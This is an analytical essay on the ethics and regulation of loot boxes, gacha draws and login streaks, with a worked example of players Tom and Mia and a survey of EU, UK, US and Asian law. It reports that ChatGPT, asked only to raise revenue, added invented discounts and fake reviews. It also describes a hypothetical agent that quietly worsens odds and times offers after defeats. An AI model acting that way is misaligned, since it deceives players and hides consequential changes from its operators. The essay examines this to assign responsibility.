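Researchers could test fairly cheaply how a stated goal affects the games that AI models design. They would give several current models the same brief, such as a free fantasy game that needs a login calendar, an energy system and a shop for a new hero, and change only the goal. One version would give no goal, another would ask for higher revenue and retention, and a third would ask for the same revenue while protecting players from overspending. The third version would fill a gap left by Chen and colleagues, who tested business goals and human values only separately.

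Coders would judge the designs without knowing the model or the goal, and without reading explanations that might reveal them. Much of the scoring would need no judgement. The researchers could use the odds and prices to calculate what the hero would cost on average and for the unluckiest tenth of players. They could also count how many times a day a player must return to avoid losing a reward, and record whether the model warned about any of this or asked how old the players would be.

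By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, about 150 designs per goal would be enough to detect a rise as large as the one Chen and colleagues found. Professional game designers should receive the same briefs, because otherwise the test could not show whether AI makes these mechanics any worse than people already do.

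## When designing for engagement is wrong

Researchers who audit AI-built shops have counted both bright buttons and invented customer reviews as dark patterns, though few people would call the two equally wrong. Deciding which designs are wrong requires an ethical argument, and critics of game companies mostly rely on four. They argue that some designs manipulate players, exploit their weaknesses, involve deals with children who cannot properly agree to them, or replace players' own reasons for playing.

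An example can test these arguments and the replies to them. For three weeks, a fantasy game sells draws for a new hero at $2 each. Each draw has a 1% chance of success, the game guarantees the hero by draw 90, and the count toward that guarantee resets when the event ends. Players can see all of these terms in the shop. By the earlier calculation, a player who keeps drawing until the hero arrives pays $119 on average and $180 at most. Tom, who is 30 and earns a wage, and Mia, who is 12 and gets $10 a week in pocket money, both see the offer.

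### Manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. "Covertly" means that people do not notice the influence and could not easily discover it. Persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which removes their other options, are both done openly. Lying is one form of manipulation, but a manipulator can also play on guilt, temptation or mental shortcuts without saying anything false.

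The argument then runs as follows:

1. Covert influence of this kind damages people's autonomy, their ability to decide for reasons they recognise and accept as their own.
2. Causing that damage is wrong unless a weightier benefit justifies it.
3. Some game designs influence players in this way.
4. Higher revenue is not a weighty enough benefit.
5. Those designs are therefore wrong.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation damages the process of deciding, so it does some harm even when it leaves people better off. They accept that something more important, such as saving a life, can outweigh that harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues instead that people can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says a technology destroys autonomy needs evidence. The lottery experiments provide some of that evidence, since a misleading presentation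 doubled what people bid for the same prizes. But the researchers did not ask bidders whether they would disown their bids once they understood what had swayed them.

The third premise depends on what a player understands. Tom's offer is mostly open because he knows the odds, the price and the deadline, and has seen enough countdown clocks to recognise a sales tactic. It would become manipulative if the game showed him the offer just after a narrow defeat because software had learned that he pays at such moments. Mia sees the same clock but may not realise that the company chose the deadline to hurry her, so a screen that is open to an adult can be covert to a child.

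Games can also influence players through gameplay without their knowing. Internet Policy Review cites a design disclosed by Activision Blizzard that would encourage spending by giving spenders favourable matches. The disclosure doesn't prove the design was used, but under such a system, a player who bought a sword and then won more often would naturally credit the sword rather than the matchmaking.

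The puzzle game that secretly gave easier boards to players who were losing interest is harder to judge. Most players like winning, and the change did them no obvious harm. But it also made them more willing to pay at the next gate, and they could not notice it. The Norwegian Consumer Council wants companies to tell players in plain language when an algorithm is trying to influence their behaviour and what it was trained to achieve, and to let them play without it. If a company would lose money by telling players about the easier boards and letting them play without them, it has a reason to doubt that players would agree to them.

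### Exploitation

A blunt version of this argument is that game companies profit from people who cannot control their spending, and that this is wrong. Few people would dispute the moral claim, but the factual one is less certain. The Norwegian Consumer Council thinks much of the industry's income probably comes from "problem gamblers" rather than from wealthy people enjoying themselves. The survey of *Heroes of the Storm* players fits that view but included only 15 problem gamblers, and payment records do not show who can afford what they spend.

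*Transparency Isn't Enough* (Cohen, 2026) gives a version of the exploitation argument that does not depend on addiction. It defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of a vulnerability, through either the terms of a deal or the way it comes about. The victim may still gain from the deal. A worker who accepts $2 a day is better off than with nothing, but her employer is exploiting her if her work is worth far more.

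Cohen argues that the terms can be unfair because the developer has a temporary monopoly over a player inside its game, so no rival can offer Tom the same hero for less. The process can be unfair because playing changes what people want. It narrows their attention and creates loyalties, so a player may want something after an evening of play that he would not have wanted before. Good games ordinarily have these effects, even on players who know all the odds.

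The usual reply is that adults may spend their money on what they enjoy. Petrovskaya (2022) argues in *Why microtransactions may not necessarily be bad* that some people enjoy opening loot boxes as others enjoy gambling, and that some want to support the developers. In one example, a rich player might buy box after box to find an outfit for a friend, which an outsider who sees only the spending could mistake for a problem. Some developers also consider free games fairer than games with an entry price, because players can try them first and pay only if they like them.

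This reply works for Tom if he reads the odds, decides the hero is worth up to $180 and still thinks so a month later. Cohen's monopoly point is weak in his case at the start, since many luxuries have only one seller and he can decline. It is stronger after 60 failed draws, when stopping means losing everything he has put towards the guarantee. The seller then has a hold over him that it did not have at the first draw. Letting the count carry over to the next event would remove most of that hold while keeping the draw available.

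A second reply is that a few payers let most people play for free. Suppose a game has 50,000 players, of whom 1,000 pay. In one month, 980 of them spend $10 each and 20 spend $500 each, which those 20 cannot afford. The game earns $19,800, just over half of it from the 20. A monthly cap of $100 per player would cost the company $8,000, or 40% of its income. To replace that, it would need about 16 cents from each of the 49,000 free players, roughly twice what the easier boards added per player in the puzzle game.

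That is a real cost, though not an impossible one. If the 20 were rich and happy, the arrangement would resemble a theatre where wealthy patrons subsidise the cheap seats. But here, 20 people's rent money funds free entertainment for 49,000 people, and the 20 never agreed to this. The number of people who benefit doesn't settle whether this is fair to the 20 who pay.

Petrovskaya's paper also objects to judging in-game purchases only by their effects on players, because jobs and better games are effects too, and because nobody had shown that the purchases cause the harms associated with them. Later studies that followed players over time have somewhat strengthened the case that they do, but haven't settled it. That uncertainty does not favour the seller. The paper grants that people should act on the consequences they have reason to expect, which could justify protecting players before harm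 is proven.

### Children

Agreeing to a deal makes it fair only if you can understand it and weigh it against your other interests, and a 12-year-old often cannot do this with a random draw. Susser and colleagues count the mental and emotional skills needed to think a choice through as part of autonomy. Those skills develop with age, so Mia's click is weaker consent than Tom's even if both read the same odds.

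Many children face such choices. The Norwegian Consumer Council cites a 2020 survey in which 28% of Norwegians aged 9 to 18 had paid for loot boxes. Among boys aged 15 and 16, the share was 55%. In a 2019 British survey, 44% of 11- to 16-year-olds who knew about loot boxes had spent money on them.

The guarantee caps Tom's loss but does almost nothing for Mia. Her pocket money over three weeks is $30, which buys 15 draws and a 14% chance of getting the hero. Reaching the guarantee would take 18 weeks of pocket money, and the event ends long before then. She can get there only with someone else's money, so for her the guarantee is mainly a reason to ask her parents for more, or to use their card without asking.

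Parents decide on most of what a 12-year-old buys, so the argument that they can consent for their children has some force. But they have to know what they are agreeing to, and that is hard to work out from the receipts they see.

The objection is to the combination of chance, a deadline and a price Mia cannot judge, not to selling things to children. Children buy sweets, comics and toys, and few people object. If the game sold the hero for a fixed $10, Mia would know exactly what she was getting and what it cost. The council therefore wants paid random content and pay-to-win features kept out of any game that minors are likely to use. This rule would also affect Tom, because few top-earning loot box games are rated for adults only.

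### When the streak becomes the reason to play

The first three arguments are mostly about money. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has one that applies even to a login streak that costs nothing and that the player fully understands.

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple who missed operas and cancelled dinners on a long-planned European holiday because they had not reached their Fitbit step goals. Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when people have rich or still unformed values, their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, such as a score, and that version comes to dominate their decisions unchanged. Their stated values need not change. For example, an academic may sincerely say she cares about truth while judging each of her papers by its citations.

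A player might start a game to explore it with a friend. Two months later she still says that is why she plays, but on most evenings she logs in at 11:50, collects the reward that keeps her streak alive, and leaves. The streak counts days because the company measures retention in days, and she has adopted the company's target as her own.

Consent does not solve this problem, because Nguyen objects to the values people adopt, not how they adopt them. He compares a captured value to a software licence that someone accepts with one click and no say in the details. Institutions choose measures that are easy to count, but people do better with values they adjust through experience. Nguyen was miserable rock climbing when he tried to climb ever harder routes, and happy once he aimed to move gracefully. He is less sure that value capture violates autonomy. He dropped an earlier version of that argument,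 partly because people get most of their values from others anyway.

He also does not think value capture is always wrong. People trade some control over their values for motivation, and the trade may be worth it. Ridge (2021) argues in *The Value of Value Capture* that it can even help people with addictions. A daily streak in a language app can be worth keeping for someone who wants to learn Spanish and would otherwise give up. A game's login streak needs a similar benefit to the player to justify it, and getting people to log in is a benefit to the company.

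Game designers can answer that every good game is built to hold attention and that every game gives players artificial goals. Nguyen would agree about the goals. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), he asks in his book *The Score* why mechanical scoring brings so much joy in games but drains the life out of work and public institutions. One difference is that basketball players can stop caring about points after the final whistle, while a streak still matters after the player has closed the game. In an interview for Audible's *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, Nguyen worries that in games too, people may stop choosing their own scoring systems and let large institutions set them.

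Michigan Public (2026) reports that the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll met people who had played slot machines for 24 or even 48 hours, and some who wore adult nappies so that they would not have to get up. People also stay up all night with novels, so hours alone don't distinguish the two. It matters more whether the person is glad afterwards and whether the activity offers places to stop, such as the end of a chapter. A video slot machine is ready for the next bet at once.

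In the test case, the counter that reads "63 of 90" is a score. Tom wanted the hero so he could play alongside his friends, but he may come to want to finish the count. If he can step back and ask whether the hero is still worth it, he is using the counter and has not been captured by it. Mia is more exposed, because Nguyen's definition of capture includes people who are still working out what they value and take a ready-made goal as a shortcut.

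### Trading cards and small studios

Defenders of loot boxes often point out that shops have sold children capsule toys and random packs of trading cards for decades. The comparison is fair. Tampere University's *Loot Boxes, Microtransactions and Freemium Games* summarises a principle for testing it from a 2021 article by the philosopher Erica Neely, which is that whatever is acceptable for one person is acceptable for anyone else in the same circumstances. Anyone who accepts card packs but rejects loot boxes must therefore name a relevant difference between them.

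Neely names two differences between gacha draws and packs of collectible cards. Buyers cannot judge whether a random reward is worth its price if the developer hides the odds, and collectible card players expect random packs. The first does not apply to the test case, which publishes its odds. The second is weak because gacha players also expect draws. Better differences are that a card buyer pays in ordinary money, owns the card, and can swap or sell it. Card packs also don't send notifications or use data to predict when a buyer is likely to pay, and the cards still work after the maker stops supporting the game.

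These differences separate most loot boxes from most card packs, but they are matters of degree. A game that priced draws in dollars, allowed trading and never personalised its offers would be close to a card shop. For Mia, the comparison might also be a reason to object to card packs. Adults have long tolerated selling random packs to children, but that doesn't prove they were right to. Capsule toys raise less concern because each one is cheap, the child leaves with a toy, and there is no counter to make the next one seem necessary.

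Neely also considers the hero's advantage unfair if players can get it only by paying, just as it would be unfair if a baseball player could buy a fourth strike. Tom's informed consent does not resolve this objection, because his opponents are the ones who lose out.

The last common reply is that restrictions would burden small studios. Ben Egliston, a digital media researcher quoted by Happy Mag, says that developers who manipulate players are working in a platform economy that exploits small developers, rewards established companies and pushes everyone towards constant optimisation. These pressures affect who deserves the blame more than what the studio may do to Mia, because a struggling business still has to meet basic standards.

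The burden on small studios also depends on the remedy. Checking players' ages costs money that a three-person studio may not have. But selling the hero at a fixed price needs less code than a draw with a pity rule, and a small studio has too few players to tune a draw well. Concern for small studios is therefore a much better argument for simple remedies than for keeping the draw.

### Predatory monetisation

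Researchers often group these complaints under the label "predatory monetization". King and Delfabbro's *Predatory monetization schemes in video games* uses the term for purchasing systems that disguise or withhold the true long-term cost until players are financially or psychologically committed.

Petrovskaya and David Zendle collected players' descriptions of purchases that they found misleading, aggressive or unfair, and sorted them into 35 types. They proposed that a design is harmful, rather than merely annoying, if people can clearly identify it in the game, it has measurable consequences for players, and it is forced on them. Limited storage space for players who do not pay is one example. Petrovskaya adds that opinions about what counts as a problem may be biased, because men have dominated games criticism while free mobile games attract more women.

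In the test case, the shop lists the price of one hero but not the cost of keeping up. If a new hero arrives every six weeks, getting them all will cost about $1,000 a year on average. King and Delfabbro's definition could cover that, but Petrovskaya and Zendle's criteria probably would not, because Tom can play without the hero. Neither approach fits a free login streak well, since the first concerns money and the second concerns compulsion.

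Three questions are easier to use than either definition:

- **Would the design still work if the company explained it to the player?** An invented discount would not, and a fixed price would.
- **Can the player stop today without losing what they have paid for?** Tom cannot after 60 failed draws, unless the count carries over.
- **Does the design earn most of its money from people it harms?** In the invented game with 20 overspenders, it does.

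A design that fails the first question is almost certainly manipulative, but passing is weaker evidence that a design is not. In the lottery experiments, extra information about the odds barely lowered people's bids. Susser and colleagues likewise doubt that telling people about manipulation is enough to neutralise it, and Cohen thinks casinos have shown the weaknesses of self-imposed spending limits. Cohen would give players a say in how a game charges them, which at least lets them make that decision while they are not playing.

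The third question needs data that only companies have. "Most" is also an arbitrary line, because a game that earned 30% of its money from people in serious trouble would still be hard to justify. A company could survey its paying players to work out how much it would lose by capping the spending of those in difficulty. A company that chooses not to find out is already taking a moral risk with its players' money.

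### Who is responsible when AI designs the offer

Suppose the test game comes from a three-person studio whose owner tells an AI agent to raise revenue from the next event. The agent moves the guarantee from draw 90 to draw 120 and shows players the offer just after narrow defeats. The hero's average cost rises from $119 to $140, and the maximum rises from $180 to $240. The owner sees revenue go up and never reads the changes.

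This is awkward for Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation, which requires intention, because the owner wanted money and did not intend to exploit anyone's frustration. Petrovskaya's paper also distinguishes clumsy design from deliberately malicious design, and suggests that the developer's intent should affect our judgement. A studio that uses an AI agent carelessly can produce the same effects as one that is deliberately malicious.

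The studio still seems responsible for changes made by an AI agent, because it set the goal, could have read the changes, and keeps the money. If the owner knows what the agent did and leaves it in place, the result is also intentional. Not looking is an excuse only for someone who had no reason to look, and the audits of AI-built shops have given everyone a reason. Petrovskaya cites research showing that studios already divide monetisation among existing staff or hand it to outside experts, so that no one person is in charge of it.

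Others share the responsibility to the extent that they could have prevented the harm. A tool vendor chooses its agent's default goals and what the agent reports, and could make it flag any change to odds or guarantees. The model developer is further from the players, but it can train the model to warn users or refuse, and it alone can change how the model behaves for every customer. App stores take a share of sales, and because they set rules for all their games, they can restrain every studio without putting the more scrupulous ones at a disadvantage.

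OpenAI's *Usage policies* (November 2025 version) forbid customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities, or help minors get age-restricted goods or activities. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits deceiving others for financial gain. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026, updated in September) list gambling as a prohibited product, but they cover what merchants sell through OpenAI's shopping features, not the code that ChatGPT writes for a game.

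Under these rules, a studio could probably ask ChatGPT to program a draw with published odds and a guarantee. Asking it to find players with poor control over their spending and send them more offers would break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. A request to "raise revenue" breaks no rule, but in the shop experiment a similar request was enough for ChatGPT to add invented discounts and reviews. A usage policy restricts what customers may request, so it does little to prevent manipulation that the model adds unasked. Whether such manipulation reaches players depends on how the developer trains the model and whether anyone at the studio reads the result.

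## Laws, regulators and court cases

An AI company's usage policy binds only its customers, and the company can rewrite it at any time. Governments have approached gambling-like mechanics through three bodies of law. Gambling law bans loot boxes that meet the legal definition of a bet, or requires a licence for them. Consumer and child protection law treats loot boxes as purchases and regulates how companies sell them. AI law covers software that manipulates people, whatever it sells.

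### Stake, chance and a prize of value

Most gambling laws apply when the player stakes something of value, chance at least partly decides the result, and the winner gets a prize of value. A paid loot box almost always meets the first two conditions, so courts and regulators have argued mostly about the prize.

The hero costs $2 a draw at odds of 1%. If the company locks him to the player's account, nobody can turn him into money, so the draw is not gambling in a country that counts only prizes with a money value. If the company instead opens a marketplace where players sell heroes to one another, and this one sells for $120, each $2 draw has an expected resale value of $1.20, ignoring the guarantee and the lesser prizes. The draw then works like a lottery that pays back 60% of the stakes, and the company may need a gambling licence even though the draw screen looks the same.

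Many games fall between these cases because the company forbids players to sell items but they do so anyway, often by selling whole accounts on outside websites. Regulators then have to decide whether a forbidden market gives the prize a value.

Under this test, being able to resell an item counts against the seller in gambling law, so a company is safer if its customers can never get any of their money back. But resale benefits the item's owner, and it was one of the differences that made card packs look fairer than loot boxes.

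### Belgium, the Netherlands, Austria and the UK

Belgium defines gambling more broadly than the other three countries. Its 1999 gambling act covers any game in which players stake something, chance plays even a minor part, and someone can lose the stake or gain something of any kind. In April 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission, the national regulator, concluded that paid loot boxes in *FIFA 18*, *Overwatch* and *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* broke the law. It did not need to show that anyone could sell the contents. The maximum penalties are five years in prison and an €800,000 fine, and courts can double them when the players are minors. EA stopped selling *FIFA*'s paid currency in Belgium in January 2019, but many other companies kept their loot boxes on sale.

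The Dutch gambling regulator examined ten games in the same month and objected to the four whose prizes players could trade. It later ordered EA to change its *FIFA* packs or pay penalties of up to €10 million, because players were breaking EA's rules by selling cards and accounts outside the game. A court in The Hague agreed in 2020, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, overturned the order in March 2022. It held that the packs were not a game in their own right, because most players open them to build a team for football matches, and skill decides those matches.

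In early 2023 a district court in Hermagor, Austria, ordered Sony, which had sold *FIFA* packs through its PlayStation store, to refund a player about €338. Other lower courts in Austria disagreed with one another until the Supreme Court ruled in December 2025 that the packs were not gambling, again because players use the cards in a game of skill.

Under the UK's Gambling Act 2005, a game counts as gambling only if players can win money or "money's worth". Skill is a weaker defence there, because the Act also covers games that mix skill with chance. According to *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the government of the day concluded in 2022 that loot boxes fall outside the Act. It accepted that loot boxes are associated with gambling harms but said that nobody had established a causal link.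 Some businesses built on random items may still need a licence, because the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, has long held that a company needs one if players can readily turn their prizes into money. In 2017 it secured the conviction of two men behind FutGalaxy, a website where people gambled with *FIFA* coins.

| Country | What decides the matter | Hero locked to the account | Hero that players can sell |
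|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Any gain or loss from a game with some chance | Gambling | Gambling |
| UK | Whether the prize is money or money's worth | Not gambling | Gambling that needs a licence |
| Netherlands | Whether the draw is a game in its own right | Probably not gambling | Depends on the rest of the game |
| Austria | Whether chance outweighs skill in the game | Probably not gambling | Depends on the rest of the game |

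Under the Dutch and Austrian reasoning, the legality of a draw depends on the rest of the game. A pack that is lawful in a football game might be unlawful in a game like *Raid*, which offers little besides its draws. A regulator therefore has to analyse each game separately, which takes years. The Dutch case lasted from 2018 to 2022, and four new editions of *FIFA* came out in that time.

### The lawsuits in New York and Washington

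American states write their own gambling laws. In New York and Washington state, the legal definition of "something of value" includes money, property and the privilege of playing a game without charge, so a prize can count even if nobody can sell it.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Valve in February 2026 over the loot boxes in *Counter-Strike 2*, *Team Fortress 2* and *Dota 2*. Players pay for a key to open a box and can sell what they find on Valve's market, where the company takes a share of each sale. Valve pays sellers in store credit, which buys games and hardware, while outside websites pay cash for the items. The state alleges that this is illegal gambling. Valve disputes that and compares its boxes with packs of trading cards. If the state wins because players can sell the items, other companies could avoid the ruling by making their items unsellable.

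Players have also sued Valve in Washington, its home state, where an earlier case helps them. *Big Fish Casino* let people play slot machines with virtual chips that they could never cash in. In 2018 a federal appeals court held in *Kater v. Churchill Downs* that the chips were still a thing of value under Washington law, because a player needed them to keep playing. The companies behind the game later settled for $155 million. A loot box that sometimes pays out free draws fits this reasoning better than one that contains only outfits, because free draws extend play. In 2017 another federal appeals court reached the opposite result under Maryland law, in a case about a virtual casino inside the game *Game of War*.

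### Rules on odds, spending and children

Consumer law avoids these arguments about value. It lets a government regulate the price and odds of loot boxes, and the age of buyers, without deciding whether loot boxes are gambling.

China was early to require game companies to disclose odds. Since May 2017, they have had to publish the contents of their random draws and the chance of each result. The same rules stopped them from selling draws directly for money, so Blizzard began selling Chinese *Overwatch* players a small amount of in-game currency and adding the loot boxes as a gift. China also caps children's spending, at ¥200 a month (around $28) for players aged 8 to 15. That is less than Mia's pocket money, but the cap would stop her from running up hundreds of dollars on a parent's card.

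In December 2023 China's games regulator proposed going much further by banning daily login rewards and the sale of random draws to minors. Shares in Tencent fell by about 12% that day and shares in NetEase, another big Chinese games company, by about 25%. These falls are a rough measure of how much investors think such features earn. The regulator took the draft off its website a month later.

In January 2024, South Korea's competition authority fined Nexon, the maker of *MapleStory*, ₩11.6 billion (about $9 million) for lowering the chances of popular results from a paid item called a cube, in some cases to zero, without telling players. That March, the country began requiring game companies to disclose odds. Disclosure is of little use if a company can secretly change the odds, and proving that it did requires access to its records.

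A Brazilian law of September 2025, in force since March 2026, bans paid loot boxes in games that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use, according to the game's age rating. Fines can reach 10% of a company's Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per breach.

The United States has no federal law on loot boxes, so the FTC relies on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices and on a law that protects the data of children under 13. Its settlement over *Genshin Impact*, which binds only HoYoverse, cost the company $20 million and bars it from selling loot boxes to anyone under 16 without a parent's consent. HoYoverse must also publish its odds and exchange rates and let players buy the boxes directly with real money. In an earlier case, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million because the button layout in *Fortnite* led players, many of them children, to make unintended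 purchases.

European authorities have used existing consumer law in similar ways. The Dutch consumer authority fined Epic about €1.1 million in 2024, partly over countdown timers in *Fortnite*'s shop that gave children a false sense of urgency. In March 2025 the EU's network of consumer authorities said that companies should also show in-game currency prices in real money and should not force players to buy more currency than they need. These principles are the authorities' interpretation of current law, and companies can still challenge them in court.

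### Age ratings

In the revision of June 2026 that created the category "paid random items", PEGI also set a minimum rating of 16 for games that contain them. According to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), this moved *EA Sports FC*, the successor to *FIFA*, from PEGI 3 to PEGI 16. The minimum is lower for play-by-appointment features, at 7 for games with daily quests or login rewards and 12 for games that punish players for staying away. The rule on these features is one of the few existing rules that cover free login streaks. Australia made a similar change in September 2024, when it began to rate new games with paid random items as unsuitable for children under 15.

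An age rating usually only informs parents. A British shop commits an offence if it sells a boxed PEGI 16 game to a 12-year-old, but the law does not cover downloads, including free-to-play games. A 12-year-old can still install one rated PEGI 16 unless an adult has turned on parental controls that use the rating.

### The Digital Fairness Act, article by article

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a much broader law on 11 November 2026. It is not in force, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must first agree on a text, and both can change it. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each country had to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital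 Fairness Act* (2026) describes enforcement as the main reason for the change, because the Commission wants to pursue some cases itself and can do so only under rules that apply directly.

Six articles matter most to games.

| Article | Subject | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate | Banned | Banned |
| 13 | Personalised prices based on profiling | Banned if likely to harm someone the company knows is vulnerable | Banned if likely to cause harm |
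| 14 | Paid virtual currency | Real-money price beside each item | The same, and the currency is off until a parent approves |
| 15 | Paid random rewards | Odds and an off switch | Banned |
| 16 | Pay-to-win and pay-to-progress | Allowed | Banned |
| 17 | Features that encourage compulsive use | Off switch | Off unless a parent approves |

*The entry for minors under Article 17 follows the account in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026).*

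Article 14 deals with unclear prices. Petrov explains that the company would have to calculate an item's value from the full amount the player paid, without counting bulk bonuses. Suppose €10 buys 1,000 coins plus 200 free ones, and an outfit costs 1,000 coins. The outfit seems to cost €8.33 if the bonus is counted, but the shop would have to show €10.

Mobilegamer.biz's *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026) reports that a leaked draft of Article 15 required companies to disclose the odds of each item. Petrov describes the published version as covering the types of item and the odds for each type. This difference could matter a great deal. If companies may publish a single figure for a whole tier of items, the law would permit the combined odds that raised bids in the lottery experiments. *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes* (Evans, 2026)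 reports that the draft also requires spending limits on paid loot boxes.

Article 16 covers payment to get past artificial difficulty as well as payment for an advantage. Selling a child a way past the five-day gates in the puzzle game that Ascarza and colleagues studied would therefore be illegal. The law would also ban selling Mia the stronger hero at a fixed $10, because she would still gain an advantage over players who don't pay, even with no element of chance. Petrov notes that the trade site Game Developer found nothing in the text on how the law applies to games in which adults and teenagers play together.

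Under Article 17, players could turn off engagement streaks and notifications they did not ask for, and the Commission could later add other features to the list. A genuine deadline, like the three weeks in which Tom and Mia can draw the hero, is not obviously on it. Article 10 would cover false deadlines and many of the designs that AI models put into online shops, and its annex would list patterns that are illegal in all circumstances. The EU already bans invented customer reviews.

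Article 13 limits personalised pricing only when the company uses profiling, harm is reasonably likely, and the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. If Omolewa is right that *Royal Kingdom* charges players who have paid before more to continue, Article 13 would not stop it from doing so with most adults. A separate article defines vulnerability to include a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement, which could describe a player with a gambling problem. But companies do not have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable, so a company that avoids asking may never know enough for the rule to apply.

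Two general provisions would make evasion harder. Any breach of the digital rules would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, and Article 29 would ban conduct that undermines those rules. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that this ban covers interface design, so hiding an off switch behind six menus would presumably be a breach. The ban might also have applied to Blizzard's practice of giving away loot boxes with purchases of in-game currency.

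*EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) describes a separate enforcement reform under which the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in large cross-border cases. For national authorities, the maximum fine has to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. A publisher with €1 billion in worldwide sales, including €150 million in those countries, could face a Commission fine of up to €60 million, while the maximum national fine would have to be at least €6 million.

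The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, a period the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls short for such a large redesign of online services. If Parliament and Council agreed within a year, which would be quick, players would notice the changes in late 2028.

The proposal also covers licensed gambling. Tupikova (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object*, reports that the European Lotteries, an association of lottery operators, wants an exclusion. As drafted, the law would treat a company's loot boxes the same whether or not they count as gambling.

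### Which games count as children's games

The bans for minors apply when a company knows with reasonable certainty that a player is under 18, or when the game is directed at minors. The games industry objects most strongly to the second condition. Two trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, say the proposal treats every game rated below PEGI 18 as directed at children. They point out that ratings show which ages a game is suitable for, not who it is made for. A chess game rated PEGI 3 may have mostly adult players.

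Petrov shows how this reading would conflict with PEGI's new criteria. The criteria give a game a rating of 16 if it sells paid random items, but under this reading a game rated 16 could not sell them. A publisher would need a PEGI 18 rating to keep its card packs, and would then lose its teenage customers.

The text may be less strict than the trade bodies say. In the leaked draft, an age rating could be one sign that a game was aimed at minors, alongside others such as an audience at least 25% under 18, so other evidence could outweigh it. But Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also reads the published proposal as covering everything below PEGI 18, and a company facing a fine of 6% of its turnover is unlikely to rely on the less strict reading. Parliament could clarify the rule by stating how much weight a rating carries.

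Germany's trade association objects instead that the same bans would apply to 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds. This has some force, since Tom's and Mia's situations differ mainly in how well each understands the offer, and a 17-year-old is much closer to Tom. The FTC chose 16 as its limit for *Genshin Impact*.

Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026) quotes King's president, Todd Green, who predicts "dramatic consequences" for Europe's more than 1,000 mobile studios. The trade bodies say the proposal would leave players with fewer games and no safer. Neither claim comes with an estimate of how much European companies earn from minors, which the companies could supply and which would settle much of the argument.

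Scottish Games Network warns that the EU's rules would be costly for small studios, because those outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative there, and even those without aggressive sales tactics would have to pay for legal reviews. British developers with players in the EU would still have to comply after Brexit, because the rules apply according to where the player is. Scottish Games Network also expects the big app stores to apply the EU's rules everywhere, which would give players in other countries protections that their own governments never passed.

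Consumer groups support the proposal but want it to go further. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from BEUC, the umbrella body for European consumer organisations, calls for a complete ban on paid loot boxes, pay-to-win mechanics and premium currencies, for adults as well as children. BEUC also wants in-app purchases to carry the normal 14-day right to cancel. In November 2025 the European Parliament took a position between these two, asking for a ban on paid random content in all games that minors are likely to access, according to *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. That could cover more games than a ban on those aimed at minors, so Parliament may tighten this part of the proposal even if it loosens the use of ratings.

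### The UK's four-point plan

The British government has kept to voluntary measures. The industry published guidance in July 2023. On 4 December 2026 the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) announced a further plan, after research it had commissioned found that existing protections were not fully effective. The government wants no child to be able to use paid loot boxes without the permission of a parent who understands the risks.

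The plan has four points:

- stronger tools for checking players' ages
- better awareness of the risks
- clearer information
- monitoring and reporting

Ukie, the trade body for British games companies, agreed to lead its members in carrying out the plan. Its chief executive, Nick Poole, welcomed the government's recognition of the measures already in place, including PEGI's new ratings.

DCMS announced no fines or deadline. Under its plan, a British parent could still approve a purchase that the EU proposal would ban, and adults like Tom would get little beyond clearer information. Age checks would help with a weakness in the EU's approach, though, because a ban on sales to known minors does little when a company doesn't know how old its players are.

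Ordinary consumer law backs up the voluntary plan. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer regulator, has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for unfair practices without first going to court. It could fine a company for a false countdown in a game, just as it could for one on a hotel booking site.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

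Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits a short list of AI uses, two of which are relevant to games.

The ban on manipulation applies only if a case meets several conditions. The AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or effect of distorting a person's behaviour by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

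The ban on exploitation applies when an AI system exploits a vulnerability that comes from someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires a distorting effect and significant harm, but not a hidden technique. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on these bans. One of their examples of unlawful exploitation is a game that uses AI to study how each child behaves, then creates personalised and unpredictable rewards on an addictive schedule so that the child plays compulsively. The guidelines list possible harms, including lost sleep, poor concentration and trouble at school. The example combines a variable-ratio schedule with personalisation for each player, which is the main thing generative AI is expected to add.

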